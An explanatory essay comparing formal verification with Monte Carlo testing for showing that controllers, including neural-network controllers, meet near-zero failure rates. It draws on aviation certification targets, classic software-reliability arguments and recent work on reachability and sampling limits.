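# Formal verification versus Monte Carlo testing when failures must have near-zero probability

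## Controllers, disturbances and failure rates close to zero

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by measuring it and acting on it, such as an autopilot or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading goes out of range. Where a failure could kill many people, regulators ask for failure rates so low that nobody should expect a failure in the product's working life. For civil aircraft, the usual figure is about one failure per billion flight hours.

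It is difficult to show, before the controller enters service, that it meets such a demand. Engineers have two main methods. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. Monte Carlo testing runs many simulations with randomly drawn conditions and counts the failures. The task is harder when the controller is a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and engineers cannot check it by reading a list of rules.

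### A pole on a cart

In a standard practice problem in control engineering, a pole is hinged to a cart on a track, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to stop the pole from falling. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) trained a small neural network as the controller. Their set-up contains the main elements of the larger problem.

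The cart and pole are the plant, the engineering term for the physical system under control. Four numbers describe its state: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Fifty times a second, the network receives a measurement of this state and outputs a push. After training, the network is a fixed function, so the same measurement always produces the same push. Each push moves the cart, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next push. Because the controller and plant form this closed loop, individual outputs are not enough to judge the controller. A slightly wrong push does no harm by itself, but it affects later measurements, and the loop may damp or amplify that effect.

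To predict what the loop will do, engineers need a model, meaning a set of equations that stand in for the plant. The exact equations for the pole contain sines and cosines of its angle. For small angles Wang and colleagues replace them with a simpler, linear rule,

x[t+1] = A·x[t] + B·u[t],

where x[t] is the state at time step t, u[t] is the push, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers worked out from the masses, the length of the pole and gravity. Proofs and simulations alike are usually about a model of this sort, and only at one remove about the cart in the room.

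Safety is defined here as a state limit, which means the angle of the pole must not exceed a stated value at any time step. Crossing the limit once counts as a failure. For an aircraft, the limit might apply to the bank angle or the load on the wing.

The task is hard because of the disturbance, an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust hitting an aircraft. Wang and colleagues use an error in the measured angle of the pole, so the network responds to a pole that seems to lean slightly more or less than it does. A disturbance is a sequence with one value for each time step, and its size is the largest value it reaches in either direction. Within the same size limit, the error can therefore follow very different patterns. It may jump about at random, stay at its maximum for an hour, or switch sign at the worst possible moments.

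### When the model is wrong

The model will not match the real cart exactly. The pole may be heavier than the data sheet gives, or the motor may lag behind its command. Engineers handle such mismatches with a device called dynamic uncertainty: they treat the difference between the model's behaviour over time and the real system's as an unknown block inside the loop. The block takes in some signal α from the loop, such as the push or the state, and puts out a correction δ, which acts on the plant along with everything else. Nobody knows what happens inside the block. The engineer assumes only that the output is at most a fixed multiple of the input,

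|δ| ≤ Γ·|α|,

where Γ expresses how far the model may be off. Suppose that α is the push and Γ is 0.1. When the controller has never asked for more than 10 newtons, the unknown correction can act like an extra push of at most 1 newton. When it has asked for nothing at all, there is no correction. The word "dynamic" signals that the block may have a memory, so that the correction now can depend on pushes made earlier, as it would with a lagging motor.

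In the full model of Wang and colleagues the disturbance w and the correction δ stand side by side:

x[t+1] = A·x[t] + B·u[t] + B_w·w[t] + B_δ·δ[t].

The bound on the disturbance stays the same whatever the loop is doing, since an aircraft's rolling does not strengthen a gust. The bound on the correction is zero when everything is at rest and large when the motion is violent. The correction also changes the state, and therefore the next input to the block, so a modelling error can grow. With a large enough Γ, the pole might fall even in still air with exact measurements. An engineer therefore cannot account for a wrong pole mass just by allowing for a bit more wind, so Wang and colleagues bound the two terms separately.

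In one experiment, Wang and colleagues treated the cart's equations as unknown and estimated Γ, the bound on the modelling error. They fitted a linear model to data from short runs with random pushes, repeated the fit on 100 data sets resampled from the original, and took the largest deviation among the results as Γ.

### What a test returns and what a proof returns

In a Monte Carlo test, a computer draws a disturbance for each time step from a probability distribution, simulates the closed loop, records whether the state ever crossed its limit, and repeats the process with new draws. The number of failures in a known number of runs gives an estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error. If no run fails, the test gives only an upper bound on the rate, which falls as the number of runs grows. Wang and colleagues carried out such a test over one million time steps, or about five and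 a half hours of simulated balancing. They express both the measurement error and the angle of the pole in units of 0.014 degrees. With errors of up to 5 units, the angle had a standard deviation of 1.1 units and never went beyond 5.2. Had the state limit been 6 units, the controller would have passed at a disturbance size of 5. The largest size at which a given set of tests found no failure is called the tested level. It depends on the sequences drawn and on the length of time simulated. The simulated time can matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues remark that many trained networks get a perfect score over the length of a training run and then become unstable in longer simulations.

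Formal verification relies on proof instead of random draws. The engineer writes down the model, the controller and bounds on the disturbance and the dynamic uncertainty, then looks for a proof, usually with the help of a program, that the state stays within its limit. The method of Wang and colleagues works with a whole range of pole angles instead of following one angle through time. The range is wide enough to contain every angle that the loop could reach under any allowed disturbance, so if it lies inside the limit, every run does too, however long it lasts. When the program succeeds, it also returns ceilings on the state, the measurement and the push. Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation at different disturbance sizes, and the largest size for which it succeeds is the certified level. The model cannot fail at disturbances up to that level, so the guarantee involves no probability,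 but the proof establishes nothing about larger disturbances. A failed attempt at a proof is not evidence that a dangerous disturbance exists, because the range may include angles that the loop never reaches.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known demand for near-zero failure comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its rule on aircraft systems in August 2024, and the revision took effect that September. The rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". A condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is extremely improbable if nobody anticipates it in the total operating life of all aircraft of the type. The rule states this requirement in words, while the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024),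 gives a range of probabilities for each grade of severity. The guidance has no legal force of its own.

| Severity of the failure condition | Term in the rule | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Major: safety margins shrink significantly | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous: margins shrink greatly, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injury | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
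| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British aviation authority in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, however, systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of one was meant as an improvement. In both accounts, the number rests on round estimates. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed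 under it have had an acceptable record.

The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to one failure condition at a time and is an average over all of a fleet's flying hours, including calm ones. The FAA does not regard it as a forecast of accident rates, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can occur or if a single broken part could cause it. The FAA also treats design mistakes separately from equipment failures. It acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and for these it accepts "development assurance", a planned programme of checks on the requirements, the design and its implementation. The FAA therefore relies mainly on these checks to address faults in a flight controller's logic, without a measured failure rate.

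The same FAA guidance accepts 10⁻⁵ per flight hour as the probability of encountering the limit design gust, the severe gust that designers must allow for when calculating structural loads. An autopilot that lost the aircraft in every such gust would miss the target by a factor of 10,000, and a proof that covered only weaker gusts would not rule out this failure.

A program does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either correct or incorrect, and its faults are there from the first day, but its surroundings feed it inputs in a random order, so it meets the inputs it handles wrongly at random times. The same reasoning applies to a trained neural network, which is just as fixed. Butler and Finelli call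 a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours (a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour), moderately reliable if the rate is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, and of low reliability above that. If a controller handles ten inputs a second and its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, they calculate that its failure probability for each input can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far below anything they thought ordinary testing could confirm. Their calculation assumes that every input carries the same small risk, but in a closed loop the danger may instead come from a run of inputs that are each harmless alone.

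Nuclear engineers specify a reactor protection system's reliability as a probability of failure per demand, because the system spends most of its life waiting and has to work when something goes wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), who work on software reliability at City University London, report that the protection system of the EPR, a reactor then proposed for the United Kingdom, needed a figure no worse than 10⁻⁹. Twenty years earlier, the requirement for Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station, had been 10⁻⁷. They found the trend discouraging because the ability to check such claims had not improved to match. These figures are not directly comparable with failure rates per hour, but if a demand arose once a year, 10⁻⁹ per demand would amount to roughly 10⁻¹³ per hour.

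AI safety researchers now face the same choice of methods. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that testing and simulation are widely used but give no formal guarantee, that formal verification gives one but scales poorly to large systems, and that statistical methods give only probabilistic guarantees. Wang and colleagues hold that simulation cannot certify the safety of neural network controllers and that a proof covering every allowed disturbance is necessary. The opposing view is that such proofs depend on a simplified model and on worst cases that may rarely arise, so it is better to rely on extensive simulation and accept a small risk. A third view is that engineers should combine the two, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend considering both statistical testing and formal proof from the design stage.

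## What a guarantee up to a disturbance level says

The proof that Wang and colleagues look for ends in a disturbance-level guarantee, which has this form:

for every sequence w with |w[t]| ≤ w_max at all times t, the state satisfies |x[t]| ≤ x_lim at all times t.

Here w_max is the stated disturbance size and x_lim is the state limit. The guarantee covers every disturbance sequence within w_max, even one chosen by an attacker who has studied the controller, so it doesn't depend on which sequence occurs or how likely it is. Some earlier methods for neural network controllers limited the disturbance's total energy instead, which excludes disturbances that never die out, such as a steady wind.

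### A loop with one state variable

In a very simple loop, engineers can work out the worst case by hand. The state is a single number x, which starts at zero and follows the rule

x[t+1] = 0.95·x[t] + w[t].

The loop fails if |x| ever exceeds 10. The factor 0.95 includes the controller's effect, so at each step the loop removes 5% of the deviation and the disturbance adds a new term.

The worst disturbance pushes at full strength in one direction. Each past push still counts, shrunk by a factor of 0.95 for every step since, so after T steps the state is

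w_max·(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(T−1)).

The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 without reaching it. No other sequence moves the state further, because a weaker or opposite push at any step reduces the total. The state therefore stays below 20·w_max, and the guarantee holds for disturbance sizes up to 0.5, where 20·w_max equals the limit of 10. A constant push of 0.51 takes the state over the limit at step 77. For the cart and pole, with four state variables and a neural network in the loop, nobody can get the worst case from a formula, so a program has to compute an upper bound on it.

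### What the guarantee takes as given

The figure of 0.5 depends on the model, the set of allowed disturbances, the starting states, the length of time and the property that must hold.

The time span is the easiest part of the guarantee to check. The loop tolerates disturbances of about 0.54 if it has to stay within its limit for only 50 steps, and about 1.2 if it has to do so for only 10. Every simulation stops after a limited number of steps, so it tests this easier version of the problem. A proof covers unlimited time if no allowed disturbance can take the loop out of the proved set of states in one step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a program that checks neural networks, gives the conditions for such a set.

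The disturbance a system tolerates can also depend on its starting state. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) analyze a linear system with two state variables that must lie inside a given box at the third time step. The system tolerates a disturbance of 0.1380 from one corner of a square of starting states, but only 0.1166 from another. A guarantee for the whole square has to use the lowest value, which in a problem of this kind always occurs at a corner.

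Whether a guarantee holds can depend heavily on which disturbances are allowed. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied neural networks that tell a pilot when to climb or descend. They proved that the advice always prevents a near collision if the other aircraft flies level and the pilot obeys at once, accelerating at no more than a third of g, the acceleration due to gravity. They could no longer prove this when they allowed the pilot up to half of g, or when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. For the delayed response, they restored the guarantee by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

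### The statistical claim

A Monte Carlo test supports a different claim, that under distribution D the loop fails with probability below p, with 95% confidence. D must describe everything random in a run, including the starting state and how each disturbance depends on earlier ones. If real gusts follow a different distribution, p may be wrong. The confidence level describes the test procedure. As *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) explains, if engineers repeated the whole validation many times and calculated a bound each time, at least the stated share of those bounds would be correct.

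*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) claims, with 99.9999% confidence, that a learned controller has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating its constraints. This required at least 145,087 samples. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes a similar procedure: if the tests produce no failure, the failure probability is below a chosen value with a chosen confidence. Its full title nevertheless calls the controllers "formally verified". Readers who see that phrase should check whether the result covers every disturbance or only most of them.

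A guarantee up to w_max implies that the failure probability is zero under any distribution that never exceeds w_max. A low failure probability does not imply such a guarantee, since a loop that fails once in a billion runs still has disturbance sequences that make it fail. Many common noise models have no upper limit, so the guarantee does not cover every disturbance they can produce. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that a safety-critical system needs firm bounds on its uncertainties, so that large disturbances have no chance of occurring. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) treats some disturbances by their worst case and random noise by its probability, because a worst-case treatment of noise can be overly pessimistic.

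### Certified, true and tested levels

In the one-variable loop, the true level is 0.5, the largest disturbance size at which no allowed sequence can make the model fail. Saoud and colleagues call this quantity resilience. They define it as the upper end of the range of sizes at which every possible run meets the requirement, and note that it can also be read as the smallest disturbance that breaks the requirement. There is a single threshold because a sequence that never exceeds 0.3 never exceeds 0.5 either, so safety at one size implies safety at every smaller size. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) searches for the controller settings that maximize resilience.

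Saoud and colleagues calculate the true level exactly for linear systems over a limited time, but obtain only lower bounds for nonlinear systems. A neural network controller normally makes the loop nonlinear, so engineers seldom know the true level and have to work with the certified level from a proof and the tested level from simulations.

The certified level cannot be higher than the true level, because a valid proof at some size means that no allowed sequence of that size causes a failure. The tested level cannot be lower than the true level if the tester raises the disturbance size in small steps until a run fails, because below the true level there are no failures to find. This gives the order

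certified level ≤ true level ≤ tested level.

Suppose a rough proof for the one-variable loop shows only that the state stays below 25·w_max. The certified level is then 0.4. Random pushes partly cancel, so a Monte Carlo test of the same loop may well pass at 0.9. Both results are correct, and the true level of 0.5 lies between them. The proof certifies less than the true level because its bound of 25·w_max is higher than the real worst case of 20·w_max. This gap between the bound and the worst case is the proof's conservatism.

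A guarantee up to a disturbance level rules out test failures below that level only if the proof and the tests use the same model and the same set of disturbances. Engineers often prove safety for a simplified model and then test on a detailed simulator. A test can then fail below the certified level even though the proof is correct.

A single failed run gives an upper bound on the true level. If a constant push of 0.6 makes the one-variable loop fail, the true level is below 0.6, however many random runs have passed at that size. Engineers call a directed search for such a run falsification. Wang and colleagues certified the cart and pole, and also designed a disturbance to swing the pole as far as possible. For measurement errors below 0.014 degrees, the smallest size at which this disturbance broke the state limit matched the certified level, so the true level there is known almost exactly.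 For larger errors, there is a gap between the two values.

In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a self-driving car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a crossing. They calculated that the car keeps this distance under any speed disturbance of up to 2.0871 metres per second. In simulation, a disturbance of 3 metres per second led to a collision. If both figures came from the same model, the largest disturbance the car can tolerate would lie between them. But the calculation uses a linearised model of the car, while the simulations ran in the driving simulator Carla, so the upper figure is reliable only to the extent that the two models match.

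### The mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer produced an early set of such results for a neural network controller in 2019. Their test problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must climb out of a valley with an engine too weak for the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The controller fails if the car never reaches the top. The network chooses between driving left, driving right and no drive, and the disturbance adds or removes up to a fraction w of the engine's full force.

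They divided all the car's possible positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and used a verification program to list the actions that the network might choose in each one. They then worked out, step by step, which cells the car could still be in under any allowed disturbance. Once only the goal remains, the car must have arrived, whatever its starting position and speed. Repeating this for different disturbance levels w gave a guaranteed maximum time to the goal for each level up to w = 0.25. Above that, they could not prove that the car arrives.

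For comparison, Julian and Kochenderfer ran 10,000 simulations from random starting points with a disturbance that always opposed the engine, and the car reached the goal at every level below 0.5. The true level therefore appears to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The successful runs do not rule out a worse disturbance, although steady opposition is a natural guess at the worst one. They attribute part of the gap to the size of the cells and expect smaller cells to narrow it. When they drew the disturbance at random instead, its size made no difference to the results, so those simulations alone would not have shown an engineer that the disturbance mattered.

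### Above the certified level

The rough proof of 0.4 for the one-variable loop does not distinguish between a disturbance of 0.45, which is harmless, and one of 0.6, which can cause a failure. Even above the true level, many disturbance sequences do no damage. If a disturbance of 0.6 changes direction at every step, the state never moves further than 0.6 from zero, whereas a constant disturbance of 0.6 takes it past 10 in 35 steps.

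The guarantee also leaves open how bad a failure would be. An engineer may want to know whether a slightly stronger gust would carry the aircraft slightly past its limit or destroy it. Input-to-state safety addresses this by bounding how far the state can go beyond the safe set as the disturbance grows. The usual definition starts from a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The loop is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance of size at most δ,

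h(x[t]) ≥ −γ(δ) at all times t,

where γ is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with δ. In the one-variable loop, h can be 10 − |x|. At a disturbance size of 0.6 the state stays below 12, so it overshoots its limit by less than 2. The version in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) includes a ceiling on the disturbance, above which even this weaker guarantee may not hold.

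*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to an upright pendulum. The safe set is an ellipse of allowed angles and angular speeds, and the disturbance is an unwanted torque of up to 0.75 newton metres. Under two cautious controller settings, h cannot fall below −0.1, so the pendulum stays within an ellipse about 5% larger in every direction. Under a less cautious setting, the limit is −0.55 and the ellipse is about 24% larger. In a simulation with one particular disturbance, both cautious settings kept the pendulum inside the original ellipse, while a controller designed without accounting for disturbances let it swing well outside.

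This kind of bound is most useful where a small overshoot does little harm, as with a following distance that includes some margin. Where the limit is strict, engineers can choose a smaller safe set, so that the enlarged set stays within the limit at the largest disturbance they expect. The guarantee then holds only up to that disturbance level.

The disturbance can also come from the controller itself. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, trained neural networks to copy a controller already known to be safe, and treated the difference between the network's output and the original controller's as a disturbance. The worse the copy, the larger the set of states the guarantee allows, and with a poor enough copy that set may extend past the physical limit.

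## The case for proof: testing cannot reach the required rates

Supporters of formal verification argue mainly that testing would take too long. They accept that a long enough test could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but they calculate that nobody could finish it. They also object that a count of failures depends on the random draws behind it, and that samples cannot cover all the states a system can reach. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, a sound proof spares engineers from exhaustively checking the finished controller, which is expensive and may not succeed.

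### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose that a controller fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so an engineer who sees one can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline case is

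(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, they therefore support the claim that p is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons. An operation that has gone well in all 30 patients so far may still go wrong in as many as one in ten.

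For a controller that runs continuously, each hour can count as a trial. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours. A single failure during the test raises the requirement at 95% confidence to 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers repair the fault, they have a new program and must start counting again. By the same rule, the simulation in which Wang and colleagues balanced a pole for five and a half hours shows only that the failure rate is below about one every two hours.

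Butler and Finelli asked how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure. Their requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies in parallel divides the wait by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years |
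| 10 | 10⁹ hours, or 114,000 years |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours, or 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours, or 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure has a high chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ and notes that engineers have tested a reactor protection system this way. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, strongly recommends probabilistic testing at its highest safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

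### Attempts to shorten the test

Programs usually improve during testing because engineers fix the bugs they find. Engineers who use a reliability growth model extrapolate this improvement, hoping to predict a very low failure rate without having to observe it. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input required for a flight controller. The last of these bugs would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

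Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair yield diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, but only 1/70 after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

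Engineers have also tried redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that testing cannot confirm this independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure rate of the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson also found evidence against independence at failure rates that experiments can measure. When they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

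Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is

R·K·t/P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs the system receives per unit of time in service, t is the length of a mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second and the same requirement as before, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing. At one input an hour, this falls to 32 years, and at one a month to 16 days. A reactor protection system, which seldom has to act, is closer to the slow end of this range than an autopilot. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that the tester also has to check whether every answer is right. Flight controllers handle about ten inputs a second or more, so the exception does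 not help them.

### What a clean test should lead an observer to believe

The rule of three gives a confidence bound on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. For an observer who begins with no preference for any failure rate over another, they find that after a clean test of length t₀ the probability of surviving a further time t is

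t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion hours.

An observer with good reasons to trust a system can start from a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how favourable it would have to be for 1,000 hours without failure to leave the observer 50% confident that the system will survive a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already be 45.8% confident before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

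The developer's track record is one possible basis for that belief, but it supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

Proof can give us confidence in a program without our having to wait for failures. The proof for the one-variable loop took only a few lines of algebra, and it takes the same work whether the permitted failure rate is one in a thousand hours or one in a billion. A proof does not itself give a failure rate, although Rushby suggests treating it as evidence for the probability that a program is perfect.

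However, the weakness of testing does not show that proof is strong enough. Butler and Finelli say no experiment can settle whether formal verification works better than redundant programs for ultrareliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that qualified.

### The distribution behind the count

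Even with unlimited time, a tester has to draw the disturbances from the distribution the controller will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

The one-variable loop shows how much this can matter. Suppose each push is equally likely to take any value between −0.6 and 0.6. If the tester draws a new push at every step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the probability that the state is past its limit of 10 at any given step is below 10⁻¹⁷. If the tester instead draws one push and holds it for 100 steps, about one run in six fails. The individual pushes have the same spread of values in both cases, but they differ in how each push depends on earlier ones. A tester who has measured only the typical strength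 of gusts may not know about that dependence.

Resonance has a similar effect in a loop that tends to oscillate, because small pushes timed to its swings can build up a large motion. An attacker can time the pushes deliberately. Wang and colleagues designed a disturbance to swing the pole, and it exposed weaknesses in their controller that an exhaustive Monte Carlo search did not find. They therefore reject simulation as a way to certify the controller. Their result is good evidence that random draws are a poor way to find the worst case, but weaker evidence about the failure rate under ordinary sensor noise, because there is no reason to expect such noise to follow the attacker's pattern.

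Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, make the same objection to Monte Carlo estimates in fields such as satellite collision risk, where analysts commonly assume a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. They instead assume only that certain averages of the starting state are known, such as its mean and variance, and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds for every distribution with those averages. An engineer who distrusts the assumed distribution can therefore use this kind of bound, which is weaker than a guarantee against every disturbance. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and corrects for it with weights, still depends on the assumed distribution because the weights are calculated from it.

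### Covering the reachable set with samples

A tester could try to get a worst-case result by using simulations to map the reachable set. If an accurate map lies well inside the safety limit, no run can fail. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) asked how many simulations such a map would need. They consider a closed loop that follows the equation dx/dt = F(x), with no disturbance during the run. Each run starts at a random point in a set of starting states, lasts for a time T and yields one endpoint. The tester uses N independent endpoints to estimate the set of all possible endpoints. The estimate is accurate to within r if every possible endpoint lies within a distance r of the estimate and every point of the estimate lies within r of a possible endpoint. This is stricter than requiring the estimate to cover most of the probability, because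 an estimate that does so can still be far from endpoints that runs seldom reach.

Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case is at least of the order of (e^(LT)/r)^n. More exactly, if

N < ½ · (e^(LT)·R/(2r))^n · ln(1/(2δ)),

then for every method of estimation there is some problem on which the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. Here n is the number of state variables, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The constant L limits how much F can differ between two states: the difference is at most L times the distance between them. Over a time T, the gap between two runs can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(LT).

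The bound holds even for fairly well-behaved problems, where the starting set has no thin spikes or sharp outward corners and every part of it receives at least a fixed share of the samples that uniform sampling would give it. The bound does require the accuracy r to be fine enough relative to the set's size and smoothness.

With R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 210 samples for two state variables, 39,000 for four, and 46 trillion for twelve, the number needed to describe the position and motion of a rigid aircraft. At a million simulations a second, 46 trillion would take about a year and a half. If T doubled, the required simulations would take more than 200,000 years.

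A follow-up by Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, includes an experiment with simulated robot arms. Their fitted curves imply that halving the error takes about 8 times as many random samples for an arm with two links and four state variables, and about 25 times as many for one with four links and eight variables. A directed choice of starting points reduced these factors to about 5 and 19, but the number of samples needed still rose steeply with the number of variables.

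The follow-up also shows that the theorem is narrow. The difficult problems in its proof have the same equations of motion and differ only in their starting sets. The bound therefore does not apply to a tester who knows both the equations and the starting set, as an engineer testing a controller on a model usually does. It also does not apply to methods that choose each new run based on earlier ones. The follow-up replaces L with a constant that can be negative. If the loop draws neighbouring runs together, as a good controller often does, longer runs need fewer samples.

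The rule of three does not depend on n, the number of state variables, so a tester who wants only a failure probability under a known distribution needs the same number of runs for twelve state variables as for two. The number of runs grows exponentially with n when samples have to substitute for a worst-case guarantee. Proof methods have trouble with dimension too. Liu and colleagues say that the classical ways of computing reachable sets scale poorly with n.

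### Cheap computing

The best objection to the argument that testing takes too long is that computers have become fast and cheap. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) notes that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand with 99% confidence. A simple test set-up for a control algorithm already in service ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish the 4.61 million tests in four hours. By the same rule, 10⁻⁹ per demand needs 4.6 billion tests, which would take a 32-core machine about five days.

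For some small programs, testers can try every possible input and so don't need statistics. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core machine could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals, which have about 134 million combinations.

Ashmore is more cautious about software that runs continuously, where the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which Ashmore considers barely plausible. But simulators can now run much faster than real time. The one used in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) computes 390,000 steps a second on a single graphics card, with ten steps to each second of driving. If each step moves one vehicle, that is about 11 hours of driving every second. At that rate, three billion hours would take about nine years on one card, or a little over three days on a thousand.

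Developers already run simulations on a comparable scale. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the Gigaflow system trained its drivers on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the resulting drivers went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, that is one incident in about 60,000 hours. This is far more often than aviation allows for a catastrophic failure, but it is easy to measure with this much computing. Where a computer can simulate the controller's surroundings quickly, the 342,000 years are no longer a decisive objection.

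In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. But they argued that the doubt shifts to the test harness, which feeds the controller its inputs and simulates its surroundings, and to the test oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. The oracle can be slow as well as fallible. In Ashmore's set-up it took up most of the computing time, and without it each core could run about a million cases a second.

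Driving simulators show why the harness matters. The fast ones get their speed by representing the world as objects such as vehicles and lanes, while photorealistic simulators run much more slowly. Fast simulators give the controller clean descriptions of the road users around it, so billions of simulated hours without a collision would not show how often a real camera misses a cyclist.

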